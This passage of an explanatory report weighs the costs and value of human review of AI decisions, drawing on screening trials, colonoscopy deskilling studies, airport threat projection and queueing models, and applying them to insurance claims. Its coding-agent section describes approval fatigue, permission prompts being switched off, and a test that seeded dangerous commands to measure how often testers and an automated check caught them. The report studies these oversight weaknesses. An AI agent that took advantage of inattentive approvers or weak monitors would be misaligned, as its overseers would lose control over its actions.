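Swedish radiologists also kept the second reading where it was most useful. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) tested an older version from the AI series used in MASAI on Norwegian screening data. That version gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found. If that share held in Sweden, about 294 of MASAI's 338 cancers were among the 3,800 examinations that two people read, a rate of one cancer in 13 examinations. The other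 44 were spread over about 49,000 examinations. If a second reader had added the usual 4% to 13% to those 44, the 49,000 extra readings would have found only two to six more cancers.

A third advantage is that screening programmes eventually find out whether many of the women they screened had cancer. Biopsies confirm or rule out suspected cancers, and cancer registries record cancers found later. The developers of the German AI trained it partly on biopsy results and used later screenings to confirm that "normal" images were normal. An AI trained this way can learn from cancers that radiologists missed, unlike one trained only to copy their judgments.

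A newer version of the AI isn't necessarily better at catching cancers that people overlook. In the Norwegian data, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had not detected, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The update made the AI more accurate by increasing its agreement with radiologists on cancers they could already find, but this didn't make it more useful as a second reader. Some interval cancers grow after the screening, so no reader could catch them all.

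The older American CAD results may look worse partly because American radiologists were already recalling about one woman in 10, compared with one in 50 in Sweden, and had no routine second reader to discuss doubtful cases with. The trials do not show how much of the difference is due to better software.

### What the trials leave open

MASAI had no group read by AI alone and none read by a single radiologist without AI, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist contributed. PRAIM's 20 cancers are a better guide to that contribution, but only for examinations the AI classified as normal. The roughly 400 rejected recalls in Sweden suggest that, on suspicious examinations, people contributed mainly by deciding whom not to recall.

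The trials were also too short to show what years of AI support do to radiologists. In the Swedish trial, radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, and almost two thirds of all readings were without AI. This gave them plenty of practice without AI, which they would lose if every clinic adopted the system. Hernström and colleagues suggest the radiologists may have improved as they got used to the AI, because the gain in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% overall. That doesn't rule out a later loss of skill, which researchers have reported among endoscopists. Lund University says many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported screening, so there may soon be fewer radiologists working without AI for comparison.

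The results may not carry over even to another screening programme. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) notes that the only randomised evidence of higher detection comes from one country and one AI system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when researchers ran Google's system at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, they had to reset its threshold for suspicion because the live images differed from earlier ones.

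The trial results are even harder to apply to claims review. Most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms or show up at the next screening, and a registry records them, but there is no similar record of wrong refusals that householders accept. If the insurer replaced a second handler with AI, it could measure the time saved and the drop in disagreements, but not how many wrong refusals both the handler and the AI had approved. To estimate that number, it would need blind checks like those described earlier, on a random sample of refusals that nobody had appealed.

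## Reliance and skill in working services over time

Blind checks are useful only if the people doing them can still judge a case without AI. After a year with an assistant, handlers may have become slower or less careful when working without it, which would make their unaided decisions a poor standard for judging the AI. Hour-long experiments can't show whether this happens. Hospitals, a child-protection hotline, a software company and airports have recorded what reviewers do over longer periods, but few of these records come from controlled comparisons.

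### Colonoscopies on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that adopted such software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations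 after the change. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unassisted | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unassisted | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, assisted | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. If AI caused all of it, then in about one patient in 17, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas were too rare for this to be certain.

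Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, so a change in attention seems more likely than a loss of ability. That would be a form of effort crowd-out that continues when the AI is off.

The drop has several possible explanations besides the AI. One is the extra workload, according to Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025). The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test this explanation.

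The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the researchers could adjust for it only roughly. Doctors' detection rate with AI was also lower than their earlier rate without it, though that difference could be due to chance. Either healthier patients or less careful doctors would explain both drops. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls, possibly because their first three months had been unusually good.

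### A Norwegian trial that found no lasting drop

*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified only the Polish study as direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after using it. A Norwegian trial that followed doctors for longer, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. In the trial, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

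| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. But for the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a drop of about five percentage points. They found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

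Pedersen and colleagues point out a design difference that could reconcile the two studies: the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any drop might therefore disappear once the AI is gone. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection held steady after AI arrived, although it is hard to separate the effect of AI from ordinary learning over that long a period.

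A temporary drop would still matter to the insurer. Handlers who use the assistant on most files and decide a random sample without it switch back and forth, as the Polish doctors did. Their unaided verdicts might be worse than if the insurer had never bought the assistant.

In Poland, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% in examinations from the same months, but the rate had been 28.4% before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may also have overstated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group were using it on other patients and may have become worse at working without it.

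### Hotline staff who overrode wrong scores

Staff on a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, kept correcting a faulty tool for months. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the tool, which uses official records to score each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home or receive another report about them. Staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the riskiest reports, which were labeled "mandatory."

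A fault caused the tool to read some inputs as zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with staff decisions up to December 2017. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Staff were about equally likely to investigate reports that should have carried the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. When the tool wrongly showed the label, staff overrode it 43% of the time, compared with 34% for all labelled reports. Outside the top range, they were worse at spotting scores that were too high.

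If staff had ignored the tool completely, the pattern might have been similar. But they seem to have used it, because the investigation rate for reports that it should have labelled mandatory rose from 58% to 71% after it arrived. In correcting its scores, staff also seem to have identified families who needed help. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county later provided services in more than half of the cases where that score was too low and in 15% of the others.

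These staff had advantages over a typical reviewer. They had information from the call, which the score did not include, and they could open the original records to find the correct values when the tool had misread them. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They also had the authority to disagree with it, though sometimes only with a supervisor's approval. A claims handler who sees only the assistant's summary has no separate information and may miss the plumber's report, however much authority the insurer gives them.

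De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test which of these advantages mattered most. The tool's lack of explanation may even have helped. They suggest that displaying its inputs might have revealed the fault, but might also have discouraged staff from opening the original records. They also ask whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well, with less practice reading the records themselves.

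### Approval rates for coding agents

Coding agents often ask the user's permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic attributes such rates partly to approval fatigue, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

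A careful user may still have a high approval rate, because most requests may be safe. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user who rejects those 10, along with 20 that are harmless but unnecessary, approves 97%. A user who rejects 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but probably lets all 10 dangerous requests through. To tell these users apart, someone has to know which requests were dangerous.

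Users also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, though some of those rejections may reflect taste rather than mistakes. A user who has checked a plan has some reason to approve its individual steps quickly. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets an automated check approve commands for all his own code, but he still reviews what the agent writes about other teams' code.

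Users' settings show stronger signs of growing reliance. By June 2026, almost half of the agent's command-line users had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. These settings remove many routine requests from the count, so the requests that remain may deserve more attention than a 97% approval rate suggests.

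Anthropic also ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected these commands 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of them.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

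The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, or about 5%. If their misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. The testers therefore added even less to the check than their overall catch rate suggests, perhaps because the commands it missed also looked less alarming to people.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, but it may also arise because testers who approve everything quickly reach 50 requests more often. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its automated check does better than people, and it did not report how many safe commands the check and the testers would each have blocked in this test.

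Reviewing finished code takes more thought than approving a command, but developers take shortcuts there too. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, which the coding experiment with hidden defects showed to be risky. These developers also became distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems harder to find and fix. The cited findings are mostly developers' own accounts, and nobody seems to have measured the same developers' unaided reviews over several years.

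### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded errors for much longer than software companies. Security officers search X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs, which they almost never find, and people are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When an officer reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. European rules require extra training for officers who score too low, and some airports tie rewards or penalties to the scores.

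In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. About 2.9% of bag images contained one. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Across 1,184 of these tests, officers who were better at finding planted threats were also better at finding the real items. The odds of finding a real item were nearly 50% higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in an officer's score on planted threats.

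The scores are therefore some indication of how well officers find real threats, but they overstate it, because officers found planted threats more often than real ones. The scores also became less informative over the four years, because the average rose and officers therefore differed less from one another. In the first six months, 93 planted threats per officer were enough for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between officers, but in the last six months it took 189.

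The officers may have become better at their job, or they may have learned to recognise the pictures. They saw an average of 345 planted threats every six months, or about 2,760 in four years. The pictures came from two collections of about 1,000 each, and the airport replaced as little as 10% of them a year. Buser and colleagues could not separate skill from familiarity, so they recommend replacing easy pictures when average scores approach 90%.

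Some planted threats also look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 officers examined bag images with and without planted threats. In about one image in six, the threat sat at an odd angle to the other items, which made it easier to find. The researchers estimate that removing this clue would raise the airport's miss rate for planted threats only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The small increase is reassuring, given the earlier concern that reviewers will learn to recognise seeds.

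Neither study shows how much planted threats improve attention, because neither compared officers who saw them with officers who didn't. Planted threats also don't prevent fatigue. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, cites data from working checkpoints in which officers found fewer planted threats after ten minutes when busy, and the decline then accelerated. The EU limits officers to 20 minutes of X-ray screening at a time, according to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

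A claims office could copy the system, but it would collect results more slowly. If a handler reviewed 50 claims a day and 2.9% were seeded, collecting 100 results would take about 14 weeks. The insurer would also need to score false alarms, which the airport's system did not record properly because officers reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid. And it would have to discourage handlers from relaxing after they find a seed. Buser and colleagues warn that an officer who reports a threat and learns it was not planted may wrongly assume the bag is safe.

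### Experience as a stock that can run down

Planted threats can keep an experienced reviewer alert, but the insurer also needs a supply of experienced reviewers. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this difficulty an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues explain that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in.

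Catalini and colleagues treat expertise as an economic stock that people build through routine work. Automating that work saves money now but reduces the number of people who can check the AI later. They call the loss of entry-level work the "Missing Junior Loop". They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which senior experts turn their own knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. A claims handler who writes a careful explanation of every correction may be doing this.

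Two simplified equations capture the idea:

checking capacity = reviewing time × experience

next year's experience = experience × (1 − yearly loss) + yearly learning × share of work done unaided

Suppose an experienced handler starts with an experience level of 1, loses 20% of it each year, and regains 0.2 by working unaided for a full year, so a handler who does everything unaided stays at 1. The insurer then introduces an assistant for three quarters of its claims, and handlers gain no experience from assisted work. An unaided review costs $10 at the starting level, and a handler with half the experience needs twice as long to reach the same quality. Assisted reviews still cost $7.50.

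| Years with the assistant | Experience | Cost of an unaided review | Apparent saving from assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | $10.00 | $2.50 |
| 1 | 0.85 | $11.76 | $4.26 |
| 3 | 0.63 | $15.77 | $8.27 |
| 5 | 0.50 | $20.17 | $12.67 |

At first, the insurer pays $8,125 to review 1,000 claims, instead of the $10,000 it would pay without the assistant. After five years it pays about $10,670, because the 250 unaided reviews now cost twice as much. The assistant has not improved, but it looks five times as valuable as it did at the start because the handlers it is compared with have got worse, as may have happened in the Polish study. If the insurer then used the assistant on the remaining claims too, it would save money again, but its handlers would lose experience even faster. If the supplier later raised its price or the assistant failed, going back to unaided review would be slow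 and expensive.

The result depends on the invented rates of loss and learning. If handlers lost only 5% of their experience a year and regained it at the same rate, an unaided review would cost about $12 after five years, and the insurer would still save money. The Norwegian trial gives some reason to expect a slow loss among people who are already trained. Its less experienced doctors ended with a slightly higher detection rate than they started with, so AI did not visibly stop them from learning. But they had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and they used AI for only part of it. Someone who had never worked without an assistant might do worse. In the example, a new handler who did only a quarter of the work unaided would never get above an experience level of 0.25.

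The insurer can slow the loss of skill by having handlers decide more claims without AI help, but it saves less on each of those claims. Catalini and colleagues also propose using AI to create practice cases, which could build experience faster than ordinary work does. A new handler could work through old claims with known outcomes, including wrong refusals that householders later got overturned, and learn within minutes instead of months whether each decision was right. Such practice would be most valuable if it covered the mistakes that both the AI and experienced handlers tend to miss, but an insurer's records are least likely to contain those mistakes.

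## When assisted human review stops paying for itself

Practice cases and unaided reviews both cost money, so an insurer needs to know what its handlers' judgment is worth. It can compare assisted review with unaided review, and then with no human review at all. The two tests below follow by simple arithmetic from the cost formula for a reviewed decision, not from any published study.

### Comparing assisted review with unaided review

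Assistance beats unaided review if it passes the assistance test:

saving in review cost + saving from fewer false overrides > AI error rate × fall in catch rate × loss per missed error

In Shi and colleagues' experiment, committees corrected 36.7% of Sonnet's errors without help and 20.6% with its candidate answers. If the first-stage AI gets 2% of decisions wrong and assistance saves $1 per decision, that fall in catch rate means reviewers miss about 3.2 more errors for every $1,000 saved. Ignoring false overrides, the formula gives a break-even cost of about $311 per missed error, above which assistance loses money.

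The assisted committees also reversed Sonnet's correct answers less often, by 7.3 percentage points. If each of these reversals costs $5 to correct, this saves another 36 cents per decision and raises the limit to about $422.

These catch rates may not hold in other settings. They come from online raters answering hard questions, in a comparison that may not have been randomised, and the assistant's lack of web search explains part of the fall in the catch rate. If the fall were half as large, the $311 limit would double to about $621. An assistant that didn't lower the catch rate would pass the test at any stakes, as long as it saved money.

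### Comparing assisted review with no human review

Assistance can pass this test even if the insurer would be better off without a reviewer, because unaided review may itself cost more than it is worth. On error-catching grounds, a person is worth keeping only if assisted review also passes the reviewer test:

marginal human contribution × AI error rate × loss per missed error − cost of false overrides the human adds > cost of assisted review

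The marginal human contribution is the share of the first-stage AI's errors that the person catches and the automated checks alone would have missed.

Suppose unaided review costs $5 per decision, assisted review costs $4 and a missed error costs $300, with the other figures as before. For every 1,000 decisions, assistance saves $1,358 in review costs and false overrides but adds $966 in missed errors, so it passes the assistance test. But the assisted reviewer corrects only about four of the AI's 20 errors, saving $1,236. At the committees' rate, the reviewer also reverses about 161 correct decisions, costing $804. The insurer pays $4,000 for a net benefit of $432. A trained handler would probably make far fewer false overrides, but even one who made none would fail the reviewer test.

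This example assumes that no automated check would have caught any of the errors. If the assistant can act alone, the reviewer's catch rate overstates what the reviewer adds. In Anthropic's coding study, testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but the automated check also blocked nearly all of those, so the testers' marginal contribution was only about 0.6%. If 2% of decisions were wrong and each missed error cost $10,000, a reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate would seem worth $27 per decision. With a marginal contribution of 0.6%, the reviewer would be worth about $1, before subtracting the cost of any false overrides.

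An insurer that would run the assistant anyway should count only the handler's time as the cost of review. It may also have reasons to keep a handler whose review doesn't pay for itself, such as a legal duty or the need to preserve skill.

### How the best arrangement depends on the stakes

If an assisted review costs $4 and an unaided one costs $5, assisted review is never the cheapest arrangement overall. It beats having no reviewer only when a missed error costs more than about $1,166, and at that point unaided review is better still. With a $1 saving, assisted review is the best choice for some error cost only if it costs less than about 93 cents, so the saving must be more than half the cost of an unaided review.

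The next table uses assumed costs of $1.50 for unaided review and 50 cents for assisted review. The committees' catch rates and false-override rates stay the same, and each false override still costs $5.

| AI error rate | No reviewer is cheapest if a missed error costs | Assisted review is cheapest | Unaided review is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Under $60 | $60 to $83 | Over $83 |
| 2% | Under $316 | $316 to $422 | Over $422 |
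| 0.5% | Under $1,278 | $1,278 to $1,693 | Over $1,693 |

If a missed error costs $400, the insurer should use unaided review when the AI errs 10% of the time, assisted review when it errs 2% of the time, and no reviewer when it errs 0.5% of the time. As the AI improves, assistance becomes easier to justify, but so does removing the reviewer. The table overstates the reviewer's value at low error rates because it keeps the catch rates fixed, while the effort models predict that people check less as the AI improves.

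One insurer can have claims in all three columns. Wrongly refusing a claim may do $200 of harm if it is for a broken phone and $200,000 if it is for a house fire. If the AI errs on 2% of both, catching errors would not justify reviewing the phone claims, but handlers should decide the fire claims unaided. Assistance that only fetches evidence could widen the middle range, since it did not measurably lower the catch rate in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

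### Errors that come back as work

A wrong refusal can return as a complaint or an appeal and take up the time of the same handlers. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use queueing theory to model this rework. In their model, a person spends r hours reviewing an AI's output, and with probability p(r) an error escapes and returns as extra work:

average human time per task = r + p(r) × average rework time

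Using the AI saves time only if this total is less than the time the task takes by hand. In the paper's main example, manual work takes an hour. Review takes half an hour, but 15% of the AI's outputs need rework, which takes about two hours and 20 minutes on average. The AI route therefore averages 51 minutes per task and saves nine minutes rather than 30.

Even when the AI saves time on average, the queue can get longer. One very long task delays everything behind it, so waiting time depends on how much task times vary as well as on their average. If tasks arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour and one team handles them in order:

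average wait = λ × average squared task time / [2 × (1 − λ × average task time)]

When one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes for the AI route. The AI route shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because the manual team is then close to its limit and the nine minutes saved on each task matter more.

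An overloaded team may need the AI just to keep up. If 1.1 one-hour tasks arrive every hour, a fully manual team keeps falling further behind. In the example, it would have to send at least 61% of tasks through the AI to stop the queue from growing. Above about 1.18 tasks per hour, even sending every task through the AI would not be enough.

The same reasoning applies to the choice between assisted and unaided review. Suppose that, per 1,000 decisions, assistance saves about 16.7 hours (one minute each) but handlers miss 3.2 more errors. If each additional missed error creates more than about 5.2 hours of rework, assistance takes more staff time than it saves. A complaint that involves a new inspection, a senior handler and several letters could easily take that long.

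A long queue also changes how carefully people check. In the model, the reviewer estimates the chance that an output is wrong and inspects it only if that chance exceeds a threshold:

threshold = cost of delaying other work / (effectiveness of review × loss from an escaped error)

In one example, risky outputs become more common, so the review queue grows and the threshold for checking an output rises from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9%. An insurer might see this after a storm, when many claims arrive at once and more of them are complicated. Even fully alert handlers would check less, because other householders are waiting. According to the formula, an assistant lowers the threshold if it makes review more effective, but not if it only speeds handlers through files.

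People who know which cases get little scrutiny can also exploit a predictable threshold by aiming just below it, so Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some inspections random. For an insurer, this matters mainly for fraudulent claims that the AI wrongly pays.

The model uses illustrative numbers rather than workplace measurements, and it treats all staff as a single team. If senior handlers deal with every appeal, assistance could relieve junior staff while overloading the seniors, even when total hours fall.

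### Losses that fall on outsiders

Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI looks cheaper than it is when an organisation measures only the work that returns to its own team. For example, if an insurer wrongly refuses a claim and the householder accepts the decision and pays for a new ceiling, the insurer has no rework to measure.

If the insurer bears only a quarter of the loss, as in the earlier example, its share reaches the $311 limit only when the total loss is about $1,240. When the total loss is between $311 and $1,240, assistance saves the insurer money but costs householders and the insurer together more than it saves. The insurer therefore buys too little independent judgment, even if it measures every catch rate perfectly. Compensation for wrong refusals or a cheap appeals process could narrow this gap by making the insurer bear more of the loss.

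### Many reviewers failing on the same case

Testing reviewers individually can miss the harm that a shared assistant does to a group. Suppose two handlers review each claim and each catches 70% of errors. If they miss errors independently, together they catch 91%. If they then use the same assistant and each still catches 70%, but both now miss exactly the same errors, together they catch only 70%. Testing each handler separately would not reveal this 21-point drop.

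With 50 errors per 1,000 claims, at $400 per error, that drop costs the insurer $4,200. If assistance saves $2.50 on each of the two reviews per claim, the insurer saves $5,000, for a net gain of $800. If it had tested only individual handlers, it would have estimated the gain at $5,000. The insurer should therefore apply the assistance test to the whole review process.

Shared failures can also concentrate losses in a few years. Suppose about 16 wrong refusals per 1,000 claims get past review, and the insurer decides 10,000 claims a year. If the errors are unrelated, it will wrongly refuse roughly 135 to 185 householders in almost every year. If they all come from one misread clause that matters only after a rare kind of flood, it might wrongly refuse nobody in nine years out of ten and 1,600 householders in the tenth. The average is the same, so both tests give the same result whether or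 not the errors are related. But 1,600 wrong refusals at once could overwhelm the appeals team, and many families in one town would be unable to repair their homes.

The formulas can include the risk of a bad year only if the loss per missed error rises with the number of errors that occur together. Otherwise, the insurer needs to limit that risk separately, for example by capping the chance of more than 500 wrong refusals in a year.

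### Measuring what the reviewer adds

An insurer's ordinary records include the cost of review but not the catch rate. To estimate the catch rate, the insurer can randomly assign claims to assisted or unaided handlers, then ask other handlers to decide a random sample of those claims again without seeing the AI's decision or the first handler's verdict. A senior colleague settles disagreements, if necessary by phoning the householder or the plumber.

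For each sampled claim, the insurer should record the first-stage AI's decision, the decision the assistant would have made alone, and the handler's final decision. The marginal human contribution is the number of claims that both AI systems got wrong and the handler got right, divided by the number the first-stage AI got wrong. The insurer can also use these records to count the correct decisions the handler reversed. This method assumes that the assistant could replace the handler. If the insurer would never let the assistant reverse a decision alone, it should compare the handler only with the first-stage AI.

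Blind re-review needs a large sample because errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in catch rate from 36.7% to 20.6%, the insurer needs about 120 AI errors in each group. At an error rate of 2%, it would have to re-review about 6,000 claims per group to find them. At $10 per claim, re-reviewing both groups would cost about $120,000. If the tool saves $1 per claim, the insurer would have to use it on about 120,000 claims to recover that cost.

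The second look can miss errors too. The measured catch rate is then too high, because it includes only errors that someone noticed.

Planting errors makes the test much cheaper because the insurer needs about 120 planted errors per group instead of 6,000 re-reviewed claims, and it already knows the right answers. It also has to run the planted errors through the assistant to tell which ones only a person would catch. Since airport officers found planted threats more often than real ones, the insurer should also do a smaller blind re-review to see how much the planted errors overstate the catch rate.

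### Testing whether people know something the AI does not

A person can add information even if the AI is more accurate. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test for this, which uses pairs of cases with identical inputs to the algorithm. If the human has no information beyond those inputs, any difference between the human's decisions on the two cases should be unrelated to which of them turns out badly.

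The test has four steps:

1. Match cases into pairs with the same, or nearly the same, recorded features.
2. Count the errors in the human decisions.
3. Randomly swap the human decisions within pairs, count the errors again, and repeat this many times.
4. Work out how often the swapped decisions do at least as well as the real ones. If this is very rare, the human is probably using information that the recorded features don't contain.

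Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. Hospitals can also use a standard risk score based on nine characteristics, such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days or returned to hospital after discharge.

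By this measure, the doctors were right about 55% of the time, and most of their errors were admitting patients who turned out not to need care. Admitting only patients who scored above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, but it would have sent home 27% of those who needed care, compared with about 1% for the doctors. A more cautious rule, admitting everyone who scored above 1, would have been right 60% of the time and sent home about 2% of those who needed care.

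Yet the doctors knew something that the score left out. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, the doctors admitted only one patient and only one patient had a bad outcome. In 42 of those 44, they had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome. For example, a patient may have told the doctor about taking blood thinners, which the score doesn't include. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy might have automated the decision and lost this information.

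Passing the test doesn't mean the person is worth the cost. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs provided any evidence, and the test doesn't measure the value of what the doctors knew. It also doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome, as when admission itself prevents a death. Alur and colleagues caution that there may be reasons unrelated to prediction to prefer human decision makers.

An insurer also wouldn't find two identical sixty-page files. Alur and colleagues suggest matching cases on the algorithm's prediction instead of its inputs, which might work here. The insurer could pair claims on which both AI systems gave the same decision with the same confidence, then test whether handlers reversed the wrong decisions more often than the right ones. If they didn't, their overrides would be mostly noise. If they did, the insurer would still need the reviewer test to find out whether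 the handlers' information was worth its price.

### Testing a review policy before using it

An insurer could also decide how reliable the whole process has to be and look for the cheapest way to achieve it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose this in a framework from the company Scale AI. In its simplest form, it sorts cases by the AI's stated confidence, like the rules in earlier experiments, and people review only the cases below a threshold. Then:

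reliability = share accepted × AI accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × human accuracy on reviewed cases

The organisation chooses the cheapest threshold on one set of cases, then tests it unchanged on another. The policy qualifies only if the 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target.

Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In one kind of audit, the question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They used half the cases to choose thresholds and the other half to test them, with a reliability target of 76%.

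| AI system | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to a person | Qualified at 76% | Lowest human accuracy at which it qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | Yes | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | Yes | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | Yes | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | No | None |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its confidence predicted its mistakes less well. GLM-5.2 needed the least review, and its estimated reliability of 76.2% was just above the target, but it failed because the lower bound was only 72.5%. Policies that narrowly meet a target often miss it on new cases. When Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds that only just met the targets on the first half of the cases, 46% of the policies qualified on the second half, across the range of targets they tried. Aiming five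 points higher raised this to 95%.

No clinician reviewed the referred cases, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would be right on 90% of them. This assumption is the weak point, because cases that the AI is unsure about may be hard for people too, especially if they use an assistant that shares the AI's mistakes. The last column gives an organisation a way to check the assumption. GPT-5.6-Luna's policy would fail if clinicians were right on 88% of referred cases, while Sonnet 5's would still work with a much larger shortfall.

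The framework can also include a limit on severe or clustered losses, though the clinical test used only cost and average reliability. Like other sorting rules, it leaves the AI's confident answers unreviewed, so the insurer would still need to check a random sample of them.

### What the law measures instead

EU law sets standards for human involvement that don't depend on catch rates. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits, in principle, decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much human involvement takes a decision outside this rule in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that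 its clients made the decisions.

The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that SCHUFA would escape the rules on automated decisions if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The borrower would also struggle to get an explanation, because the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA produced the score.

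This kind of scoring is lawful only under an exception, such as explicit consent, necessity for a contract, or a national law with suitable safeguards. The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains that the German court must decide whether German law provides a valid exception.

The ruling depends on how much influence the score has, regardless of its accuracy. A bank that almost always follows an accurate score draws on it as strongly as one that almost always follows an inaccurate score. The case concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it doesn't settle what happens when a handler reviews the insurer's own AI. But it suggests that adding a person who nearly always agrees with the AI may not be enough, even if that person is just as accurate.

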